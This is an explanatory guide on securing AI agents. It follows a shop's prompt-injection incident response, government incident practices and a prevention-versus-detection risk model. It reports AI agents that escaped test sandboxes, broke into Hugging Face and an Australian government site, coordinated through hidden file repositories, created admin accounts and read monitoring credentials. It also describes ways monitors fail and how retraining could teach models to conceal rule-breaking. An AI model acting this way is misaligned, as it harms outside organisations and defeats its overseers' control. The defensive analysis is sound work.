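4. *Cut network access (10:07).* She blocks every connection from the harness's machine except the one to the log store. This probably adds little against a hijacking by email, but she can't yet rule out a malicious package.

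5. *Preserve evidence (10:10).* She copies the five emails and traces, the database and mail logs, the agent's saved notes, and the exact versions of the model, instructions and tools.

6. *Undo changes (10:45).* Staff check the five runs for wrongful refunds and delete any notes the runs saved. They rebuild the harness from a clean copy. They can't take back the phone number.

7. *Tell those affected (12:00).* The shop phones the customer, explains what leaked and warns her about callers who claim to be from the shop. UK law generally gives it 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

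8. *Check the safeguards before restarting (14:00).* Engineers run the five emails through a test copy of the agent, with invented customers and the new safeguards in place. They confirm that the alarms, logs and shutdown command work, and issue new credentials. The agent restarts at 16:00 with about 25,000 emails waiting.

The third step comes before the fourth because an agent can act through many systems at once. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several connected services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the participants wanted methods to cut off an agent's permissions wherever it is running.

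The engineer has to collect evidence before making repairs, since rebuilding a machine can erase it. The engineer also can't count on recreating the incident later, because the model's output varies. Some records disappear even if no one deletes them. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) cites Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue, who describes incidents involving unapproved AI tools in which firewall records were often gone before responders arrived.

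The shop can make the six-hour pause less disruptive by planning for it. Saul (2026), who manages the AWS team that helps customers respond to incidents, advises them to prepare a decision tree in advance, covering what they can isolate without breaking their service and the consequences of doing nothing. The shop might decide to let a paused agent keep sorting emails by urgency, without access to records, so that staff can answer the most urgent ones.

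### The US government's ten practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents do things nobody asked for. The table combines this document with a summary by lawyers in the National Law Review.

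| Stage | Practice | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Limit each agent's access and network connections, and build ways to stop it quickly |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Define how severe an incident is, hold drills and give outsiders a way to report problems |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, harness, host and network, and plant canaries |
| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Attack the monitors in tests, and keep agents away from them and their logs |
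| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keep the model's weights, its surroundings and its tool calls, including refused ones |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Checks before restarting | Rebuild from verified copies and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify them and share timelines and transcripts |
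| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then volunteer details of incidents and near-misses |
| Report | 10. The public | Share information as early as feasible, where appropriate |

The agencies call AI "super intelligence" throughout the document. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order tells federal agencies to use that term in official communications. The practices aren't limited to AI that is smarter than people. The document defines an agent in much the same way as NIST did earlier in the year, and that definition would cover the shop's agent.

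The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Some of the advice doesn't apply to the shop, which has no model weights to preserve, but other parts suit it well. The agencies want policies for shutting agents down when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The shop's agent should therefore shut down if the log store stops receiving entries.

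The practices centre on control incidents, the agencies' term for cases where an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break the limits its operator has set. Actions that follow from a prompt injection or a planted backdoor count as instructed, because an adversary directed them, so the ten hostile emails wouldn't cause a control incident. A staff member asking for a former partner's address probably wouldn't either. An agent that issued unearned refunds to close complaints faster could cause one, since the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples.

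Existing guidance still covers hijackings despite this exclusion, because they meet NIST's ordinary definition of a cybersecurity incident. NIST also plans to update its general guide to incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse and malfunction. Until the guide is updated, the shop has to combine two sets of advice and may not know at 10:04 which one applies, but the first containment steps are the same in either case.

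Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave the organisations that agents break into dangerously exposed. This is only partly fair, because the eighth practice covers notifying victims, including those whose systems an agent used only to reach other systems, and the second provides a channel for victims to report what they have found. But the advice is voluntary and is meant for the company whose agent did the damage, so a victim needs its own plan. Organisations can use a self-assessment from SANS to check whether their plan would cover a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they would owe their customers.

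### How OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated environment. Without instructions from any person, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report describe several earlier chances to stop the agents.

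| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to the tests. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them |
| 5 July | After the agents' activity had crashed an internal server, OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
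| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in |
| 19 July | An alarm about unusual activity involving credentials led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI got much of the containment right on 5 July. It kept the evidence, cancelled credentials and, over the next day, closed the routes it had found. But the leaders in charge didn't know that the agents had been passing messages to one another, although another team had noticed this in May. They restarted the tests without understanding the behaviour they had stopped, and the agents were back online within a day or so.

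Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this". That is a little harsh, because a monitoring tool did catch some of it on 27 June. The larger failure that day was the decision to let the tests continue. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

Containment was much slower the second time because the agents had spread. OpenAI reports that in the first hours of 20 July its responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 file repositories the agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported shutting down all work involving that family of models by 23 July. It found one more version still running and stopped it on 29 July, ten days after the alarm. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents had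 also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool. An organisation can't assume that its monitors still work after agents have read credentials for them.

Hugging Face's own monitoring had caught the intrusion before OpenAI warned it. When its investigators asked two of Anthropic's models to analyse the attack logs, safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that the investigators then switched to GLM 5.2, an open model they could run on their own hardware. Safety filters could also block the shop's requests if it asked a commercial model to examine hostile emails, so it should test this during a drill.

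OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but that system wasn't running on these tests. The claim may also partly reflect hindsight, because during the investigation OpenAI improved its monitor to better recognise this kind of behaviour. Küsters adds in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that spotting misbehaviour in one run is different from raising useful alarms across millions of runs.

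OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. The 30-minute limit starts when an alert pages researchers and security engineers. OpenAI has also built more isolated test environments and is setting clearer rules for who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It eventually aims to shut down severe cases without human involvement.

### Longer delays at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

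Australia's government waited much longer than Hugging Face for a warning. On 18 June, US time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained access to non-public files on a Medicare statistics website run by the government agency Services Australia. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI reviewed billions of past runs and had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, so it took up to 55 days to notice the breach. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI said the delay between discovery and notification was due to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

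The email then went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. Services Australia's security team read the message almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. These delays are short compared with OpenAI's 84 days, but an attacker who was still inside could have done a lot in that time. Someone at the shop should read its security inbox several times a day, and the shop should phone any organisation that its agent may have harmed.

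In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the access and its response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*, the company promised help with the country's cyber defences and a task force with independent Australian experts to improve notification and coordination with the government.

Anthropic found its own cases only by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. In six of those runs, its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* groups the six runs into three incidents. The earliest was in April, so it had gone unnoticed for nearly three months or longer. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by early September.

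The models were supposed to be working in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that ran the test environment knew. As at OpenAI, the tests ran without the monitoring used on the company's public models. Anthropic says that monitoring would have blocked the behaviour. In one incident, a model published a malicious package that stayed online for only about an hour, but 15 real systems ran it. In another, a model concluded that its target was real and stopped on its own. The other two models kept going, so developers can't rely on a model to stop itself.

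Google's Gemini also broke into outside systems, and Parnes puts the company's delay at about four months. The security company Manifold has collected 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. The median time from the agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. The true delays may be longer, because the list can't include incidents that companies haven't noticed or announced.

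The law may not shorten these delays. Küsters argues that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the reporting rules in the European Union's AI Act, which exempts testing before a product reaches the market. But the 72-hour reporting rule for personal data applies to the shop whether a person or an agent caused the leak.

### Turning an incident into a fix, a rule or a test

The five emails exposed several weaknesses, and the shop can deal with each in a different way.

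| What the investigation found | What the shop changes |
|---|---|
| The look-up tool returned records that didn't belong to the sender | A fix: the tool checks whose record it is |
| The agent could write to any address | A policy rule: replies go only to the address on the account |
| The detector looked for postal addresses but not phone numbers | A detection rule: it covers every personal detail in a customer's record |
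| Nobody noticed the leak at 9:20 until 10:04 | A drill: staff plant a similar leak and time the response |

As with any detector, the shop should run the new rule silently before letting it hold or block replies, because a customer may well ask for a reply that mentions her sister's phone number.

The shop also adds the five emails, and reworded versions of them, to the attacks it runs after every change to the model or tools. The agencies' seventh practice includes replaying the incident against the strengthened controls. A replay would have been valuable on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its tests with the known routes closed but the agents could still find new ones. The controls might have passed the replay, so the engineers would also have needed to let testers look for other ways around them.

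OpenAI has since turned the Hugging Face incident into a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. This is encouraging for companies that deploy agents with those safeguards, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and it covers only one kind of task.

A developer can also retrain the model, but this needs more care. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and it now rewards them for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. The three agencies warn that retraining after an incident must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. If a developer penalised a model whenever its visible reasoning mentioned breaking a rule, the model might learn to break the rule without mentioning it.

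The agencies want developers to learn from near-misses as well as incidents, and the shop should learn from blocked attacks too. The reply that the harness held back at 10:00 harmed nobody, but the engineer would have missed the 9:20 leak if she had closed the alarm as a success.

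## Dividing effort between prevention and detection

The shop can't afford every safeguard at once, so it needs an estimate of how much harm each one prevents. A simple model multiplies four numbers:

harmful events a day = attempts × *h* × *l* × *m*

Here *h* is the chance that an attempt hijacks the agent, *l* is the chance that the agent's limits permit the harm, and *m* is the chance that detection misses the harmful action or comes too late to stop it. Suppose attackers send ten emails a day, 5% of them hijack the agent, the limits permit harm in 20% of hijackings, and detection fails to stop 20% of that harm. Then there are 10 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 harmful events a day, or about seven a year.

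| Safeguards in place | Harmful events a day | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Limits and detection | 0.02 | 7 |
| Detection only | 0.1 | 37 |
| Limits only | 0.1 | 37 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 183 |

Halving any of the three chances halves the harm, so the shop should start with the one that is easiest to halve. Improving detection from 80% to 90% halves the misses, and so does improving it from 90% to 95%. Switching to a more resistant model may halve the harm with less work.

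The percentages are invented, and a real shop would have only rough estimates of its own. If all three chances were twice as high as it thought, it would have 58 harmful events a year instead of seven. The model also treats attempts as independent, although attackers learn from them. On these figures one attempt in 500 causes harm, but an attacker who finds an email that works can keep sending it until the shop notices.

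### When permitted actions look normal

The model assumes that detection works equally well on all harmful actions, but it will probably work worst on the ones that the limits permit. Limits block unusual actions, such as writing to an unknown address, which a detector could also recognise easily. They still allow ordinary actions, such as refunds, where misuse is harder to recognise.

Suppose the shop tests its detector on an agent without limits, and the detector stops 80% of harmful actions. It could be stopping 92.5% of the actions that limits would have blocked anyway and only 30% of the rest. Once the limits are on, only the rest reach the detector, so it stops 30% of what it sees. The shop then has 10 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.07 harmful events a day, or about 26 a year. Adding the detector to the limits prevents about 11 events a year, not the 29 or so estimated in the first calculation.

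This also changes what the shop should improve next. Raising the detection rate from 30% to 40% would reduce the total from 26 to 22. Tightening the limits so that they permit harm in 10% of hijackings instead of 20% would reduce the total to 13, if the detector did no worse on what remained. The shop can't see this difference in a vendor's overall detection rate, so it has to test the detector on actions that its limits permit.

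### How the safeguards help each other

Narrow permissions make misuse easier to detect. If the agent's credential opens only the sender's account, every request for somebody else's record produces a refusal, which the harness can log. With the figures above, the limits block 0.4 hijackings a day. If honest emails, such as the one about a sister's present, cause another 20 refusals a day, about one refusal in 51 is a hijacking. An employee can check a day's refusals in under two hours, whereas the detector in the earlier precision calculation raised about 1,009 alarms a day.

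Refusals can also give the shop an early warning, but only if someone reads them. The limits block four hijackings in five, so an attacker who doesn't know the rules will probably trigger a refusal before doing any harm.

Limits also give a slow detector more time. If the shop holds each refund for an hour, an alarm 40 minutes into the hold can still prevent the loss. Detection can in turn protect customers while programmers fix a flaw.

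Alarms and logs show where to tighten the limits. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using monitoring data to guide patches. Darktrace, which sells behavioural monitoring, similarly argues for changing an agent's permissions based on evidence from monitoring. The shop could start by removing permissions the agent doesn't use. If the agent hasn't changed a delivery address in three months, it probably doesn't need the tool for doing so.

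### How they fail together

Some failures defeat both prevention and detection at once. The clearest case is when the same model runs the agent and judges its actions. Text that causes the model to send a customer's record may also cause it to judge that action acceptable. If the judge failed every time the agent did, *m* would rise from 20% to 100%, and the shop would have 37 harmful events a year while believing it had seven.

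A different model is a better judge, but it is still not independent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from universities, Google, Nvidia and the security firm Gray Swan, cites work in which attackers developed separate attacks on a model and its guard, then combined them to defeat both. The paper therefore argues that ordinary code should make the final decision on each protected action. In *When Guardrails Break* (2026), Darktrace executive Nicole Carignan similarly recommends several specialised kinds of analysis for detection, with a language model as only one of them.

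Stolen credentials can also defeat both prevention and detection. An intruder who uses the support agent's key passes the access checks because the key is valid. A detector that only compares activity with the agent's usual behaviour may miss the intruder if the intruder behaves much like the agent.

In the Hugging Face incident, one shared service undermined both the network restrictions on OpenAI's test agents and the separation between their runs. OpenAI had blocked the agents from connecting directly to the internet but let them use a service that supplied software packages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that this service could make outside connections on the agents' behalf. Agents in supposedly separate runs could also leave data there for one another.

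Counting safeguards doesn't reveal this kind of dependence. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim et al., 2026) records which of ten kinds of defence real agents use, from input filters to credential management. The shop could use the same list to find gaps, but it should also note what each defence relies on. If the policy engine and the detector both run inside the harness, one malicious package there could disable both, so the shop should run at least one on a separate machine with its own credentials.

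### The dispute over what to put first

Nearly everyone in this dispute wants both prevention and detection, but they disagree about which should come first. Many of them sell the kind of product they would prioritize.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports starting with limits. It compares a model to a program running on an operating system, which doesn't need to trust the program because it checks the program's requests. The paper examines 11 real attacks on agents. All of them broke rules about where information may flow, and at least six exploited agents that had more access than they needed. In one case, Claude Code required approval for many commands that could contact unknown servers but mistakenly exempted one. Hidden instructions in a code file could make Claude Code use that command to leak secret keys.

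Engineers can also tighten fixed rules without weakening existing protections. If the shop removes an action from the permitted list, everything that was already forbidden stays forbidden. A retrained model, however, may start to fail on attacks it used to resist.

Companies that sell preventive products also make practical arguments for prevention. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, points out that an agent using a valid key can look normal until after it has done harm. An unused key in a settings file produces no event for a monitor to detect. Cancelling such keys reduces what a monitor has to cover, but more than 64% of the credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

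CSO Online's *Runtime* (2026) quotes Varun Badhwar, whose company Endor Labs sells security tools for software developers. He says a security finding costs an average of $40 to deal with during development and $4,000 once the software is running. The article gives no source for these figures. They may be a fair guide to missing permission checks, but they can't apply to prompt injection, which developers can't fully fix.

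In a sponsored SC Media article, an employee of Sophos, which also sells security products, argues that companies should assume the model will be hijacked and use controls outside the model to limit the damage. The article compares this to how companies, about a decade ago, stopped trying to prevent all malware from running and began to contain it. But its recommended controls include thorough audit records as well as limits, so it doesn't support prevention alone.

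One argument for putting monitoring first is that people can't foresee every harmful action an agent might take. "In security, we always assume prevention will fail," Joe Sullivan, a former security chief at Uber and Facebook who now runs a security firm, told CSO Online. He considers detection equally important. The same article describes two incidents in which no attacker was involved. At Meta, an employee asked an assistant to help manage her inbox, and it deleted the inbox. At Amazon, an agent rebuilt a deployment environment and took an AWS service offline for 13 hours. A rule could have stopped either action if someone had anticipated it.

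Carignan adds that permission to use a tool doesn't make every use of it appropriate, and that companies can't wait for their governance programmes to mature before addressing the risk. The point about waiting is persuasive for a company that already runs dozens of agents and doesn't know what they can access. But monitoring also takes time to set up. According to Help Net Security, the SANS and AWS specialists advise collecting at least 30 days of baseline data, starting with the riskiest agents, before tuning detection rules. The agents run without tuned detection rules during that month, whereas a rule that denies unlisted tool calls works from the first day.

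A later post on Darktrace's blog describes an agent that normally reads sales records but suddenly starts listing files in another system and opening unusual connections. Each step uses valid access. The example supports narrower permissions at least as well as it supports monitoring, because a credential limited to the sales records would have stopped the agent from listing the files. The case for monitoring is stronger in situations like the shop's refunds, where the agent needs the same access to do its job that an attacker needs to steal.

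CrowdStrike sells monitoring, but its technology chief, Elia Zaitsev, told CSO Online that monitoring is the last safety net and that companies still want all the other layers.

The third position is that some agents shouldn't run at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which have no products to sell, want organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the UK's NCSC wants teams to decide, before deploying an agent, who owns it, who monitors it and who can stop it. An organisation that can't answer those questions has good reason to delay deployment.

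The model supports this position when a single event would be disastrous. If each leak costs the shop £500, about seven a year cost £3,650, which the shop may accept. If each event could release a £1 million payment, the owner might tolerate one in ten years at most. The owner could achieve the 73-fold reduction in risk this requires by cutting successful hijackings from 5% to 0.5%, harm permitted by the limits from 20% to 5%, and missed detections from 20% to 11%. Demonstrating such low rates against attackers who adapt would be very hard. It is usually easier to remove the agent's power to make payments and let it prepare them for a person to make.

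Refusing to deploy agents carries a risk that employees will use unofficial ones instead. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide from a company that sells agents, warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less well-governed tools. This is plausible, given how many employees hide their use of AI.

For a new agent, the evidence favours putting limits in place first, because they need no baseline and reduce what the detector has to find. Putting them first doesn't mean giving them most of the budget. If an agent is already running with broad access, its owner should switch on logging and have a way to stop it ready the same day, since working out which permissions it needs could take weeks.

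### How the answer changes with the case

Detection is more useful when a harmful action can be reversed. Suppose the shop's detector recognises 80% of harmful actions, but only a quarter of those alarms come in time to stop the action. The detector then stops only 20% of the record leaks that the limits permit, and the shop has about 29 leaks a year. Late alarms are still useful for a wrong note on an order, because staff can correct it. The shop should therefore put more of its spending on leaks into prevention, and more of its spending on notes into record-keeping and ways to undo changes.

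For irreversible actions, OpenAI's guide defines the "maximum completed effect" as the most serious result an agent can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision. For the support agent, it might be a £40 refund. If the agent could export the whole customer database without such a decision, the shop should add a limit before it tunes any detector.

Spending limits alone may not capture what the owner intended. In one of the guide's examples, an agent that pays invoices tries to renew a subscription that is about to lapse. Its limits allow the supplier and the amount, but nobody authorised it to make a new contract. The company needs a separate approval rule for new contracts.

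When a company builds its own agent, it can change the tools, permissions and logs. With a third-party agent, the provider runs the harness and is responsible for securing it, but the customer still decides which data the agent may reach and which actions need approval. The customer should find out what records the provider can supply. CSO Online reports that some agent platforms produce no logs. Without logs, the customer may have to rely solely on restricting the agent's data and actions.

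The NCSC advises against relying only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. A customer can add its own safeguard by placing a small program between the agent and its systems. The SC Media article calls this program a sealed tool. The agent chooses the tool and fills in a few values, while the tool holds the credential and makes a fixed kind of request. A hijacked agent therefore can't read the credential or redirect the request to another server.

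Small teams should prefer safeguards that work while nobody is watching. If an alarm goes off at 2 a.m., the shop's agent will answer about 29,000 more emails before the first employee arrives at 9 a.m. A small team could start with default-deny rules, a cap on refunds, a few canary records and an automatic pause for any run that breaks a serious rule. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, also recommends a kill switch and backups on disconnected drives, which the agent can't reach.

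The team can reduce its work further by giving the agent less independence. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the NCSC has pointed out that some agents need only make suggestions. For example, a support agent that drafts replies for staff to send would suit a shop that gets 50 emails a day, but not one that gets 100,000.

A large team can staff a response desk, build baselines of normal behaviour and investigate weak signals. AWS, which sells threat detection, recommends containing some kinds of behaviour automatically and leaving others to human judgement.

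### Testing the whole system

Testing safeguards separately can't show whether they fail together. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) tested four complete agent systems, and none withstood every attack. IronClaw, the most resistant, was vulnerable to seven. The researchers attribute its resistance partly to cautious design and partly to having fewer features to attack. All four systems readily contacted outside machines, although their designers assumed they would only reply to messages.

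The shop can test its own system on a copy with invented customers:

1. *Send planted emails.* Testers hide harmful instructions in otherwise normal requests, as OpenAI's guide recommends. They record whether each email hijacks the agent, whether the limits block the harmful call and whether detection stops it in time. They check the mail server and refund system to see what really happened, without relying on the agent's own report.

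2. *Switch off one safeguard at a time.* Testers repeat the attacks without detection, then without limits. If the complete system does hardly better than the limits alone, the detector is mainly catching actions that the limits already block.

3. *Start with a hijacked agent.* Testers make harmful tool calls themselves, choosing ones that the limits permit. This gives them enough cases to measure detection without waiting for rare hijackings.

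4. *Break the safeguards.* They disconnect the log store, stop the detector and add an unapproved action to a tool. The agent should pause or refuse the action each time.

5. *Time the response.* They run the planted-leak drill without telling the staff on duty. Afterwards, they check that the agent has stopped and that its old keys no longer work. OpenAI treats these as separate steps, because neither one guarantees the other.

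6. *Run ordinary emails too.* A system that blocks every attack by refusing most customers has failed.

The third step matters because the first produces so few useful cases. Suppose 1,000 planted emails cause 50 hijackings, and the limits permit harm in ten of them. If detection stops three of the ten, its true detection rate could be from about 7% to 65%. Testing 200 permitted tool calls directly reduces the margin of error to about six percentage points either way.

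As in the detector's own tests, some cases should involve misuse without a hostile email.

### What to measure

The tests supply most of the figures that the shop needs for the risk model.

| Measure | How the shop gets it | What to try if it is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hijackings | Share of planted emails that change the agent's actions | A more resistant model |
| Harm the limits permit | Share of hijackings in which a harmful call goes through | Narrower tools and credentials |
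| Permitted harm stopped in time | Share of harmful test calls that detection stops | A better detector, or a delay before the action takes effect |
| Completed harm | Confirmed cases in real use | An investigation of the safeguard that failed |
| Honest work refused | Share of ordinary emails that the safeguards block | More precise rules or a higher alarm threshold |
| Attack surface minutes | Time from a flaw's appearance to its containment | Faster testing, alarms or response |

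The shop should count blocked attempts separately from actual harm. Blocked attempts may rise because more people are attacking the shop or because its safeguards have improved, and the shop can't tell which from the count alone.

Attack surface minutes, a metric from the SANS and AWS specialists, measures how long a flaw stays exploitable before controls contain it. According to Help Net Security, they adapted it from dwell time, the period an intruder spends inside a system. The count starts when the flaw appears, even if nobody has exploited it.

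Take the leak at 9:20 that the shop's engineer discovered at 10:04. Suppose the fault in the look-up tool had arrived with an update at 9:00 two days earlier. The attack surface minutes would be:

- 2,900 minutes from the update to the first leak
- 40 minutes from the leak to the first alarm
- 4 minutes from the alarm to the pause that contained the flaw

The total is 2,944 minutes, although the attacker was active for only the last 44. Testing the tool right after the update could have removed nearly all of the exposure, while a faster engineer could have saved four minutes at most. The specialists use the measure for choices such as when to replace periodic scans with continuous monitoring, batched alerts with immediate ones, or manual checks with automatic containment.

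The shortest part can still matter most once an attack begins. If someone had found an attack email that always worked and sent it once a minute from 9:20, the shop would have leaked about 44 records before the pause. An automatic pause within a minute of the first leak would have limited the loss to one or two records. A single hijacked run can do its damage in seconds, so the measure is of little use for judging whether a safeguard can stop that run.

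The shop can calculate attack surface minutes only for flaws it has found, and it often has to estimate when they appeared. It also needs a rule for prompt injection, which would otherwise add minutes forever. It could treat an injection route as contained when tests show that the agent's limits block the harm, and start counting minutes again whenever a new tool or permission reopens the route.
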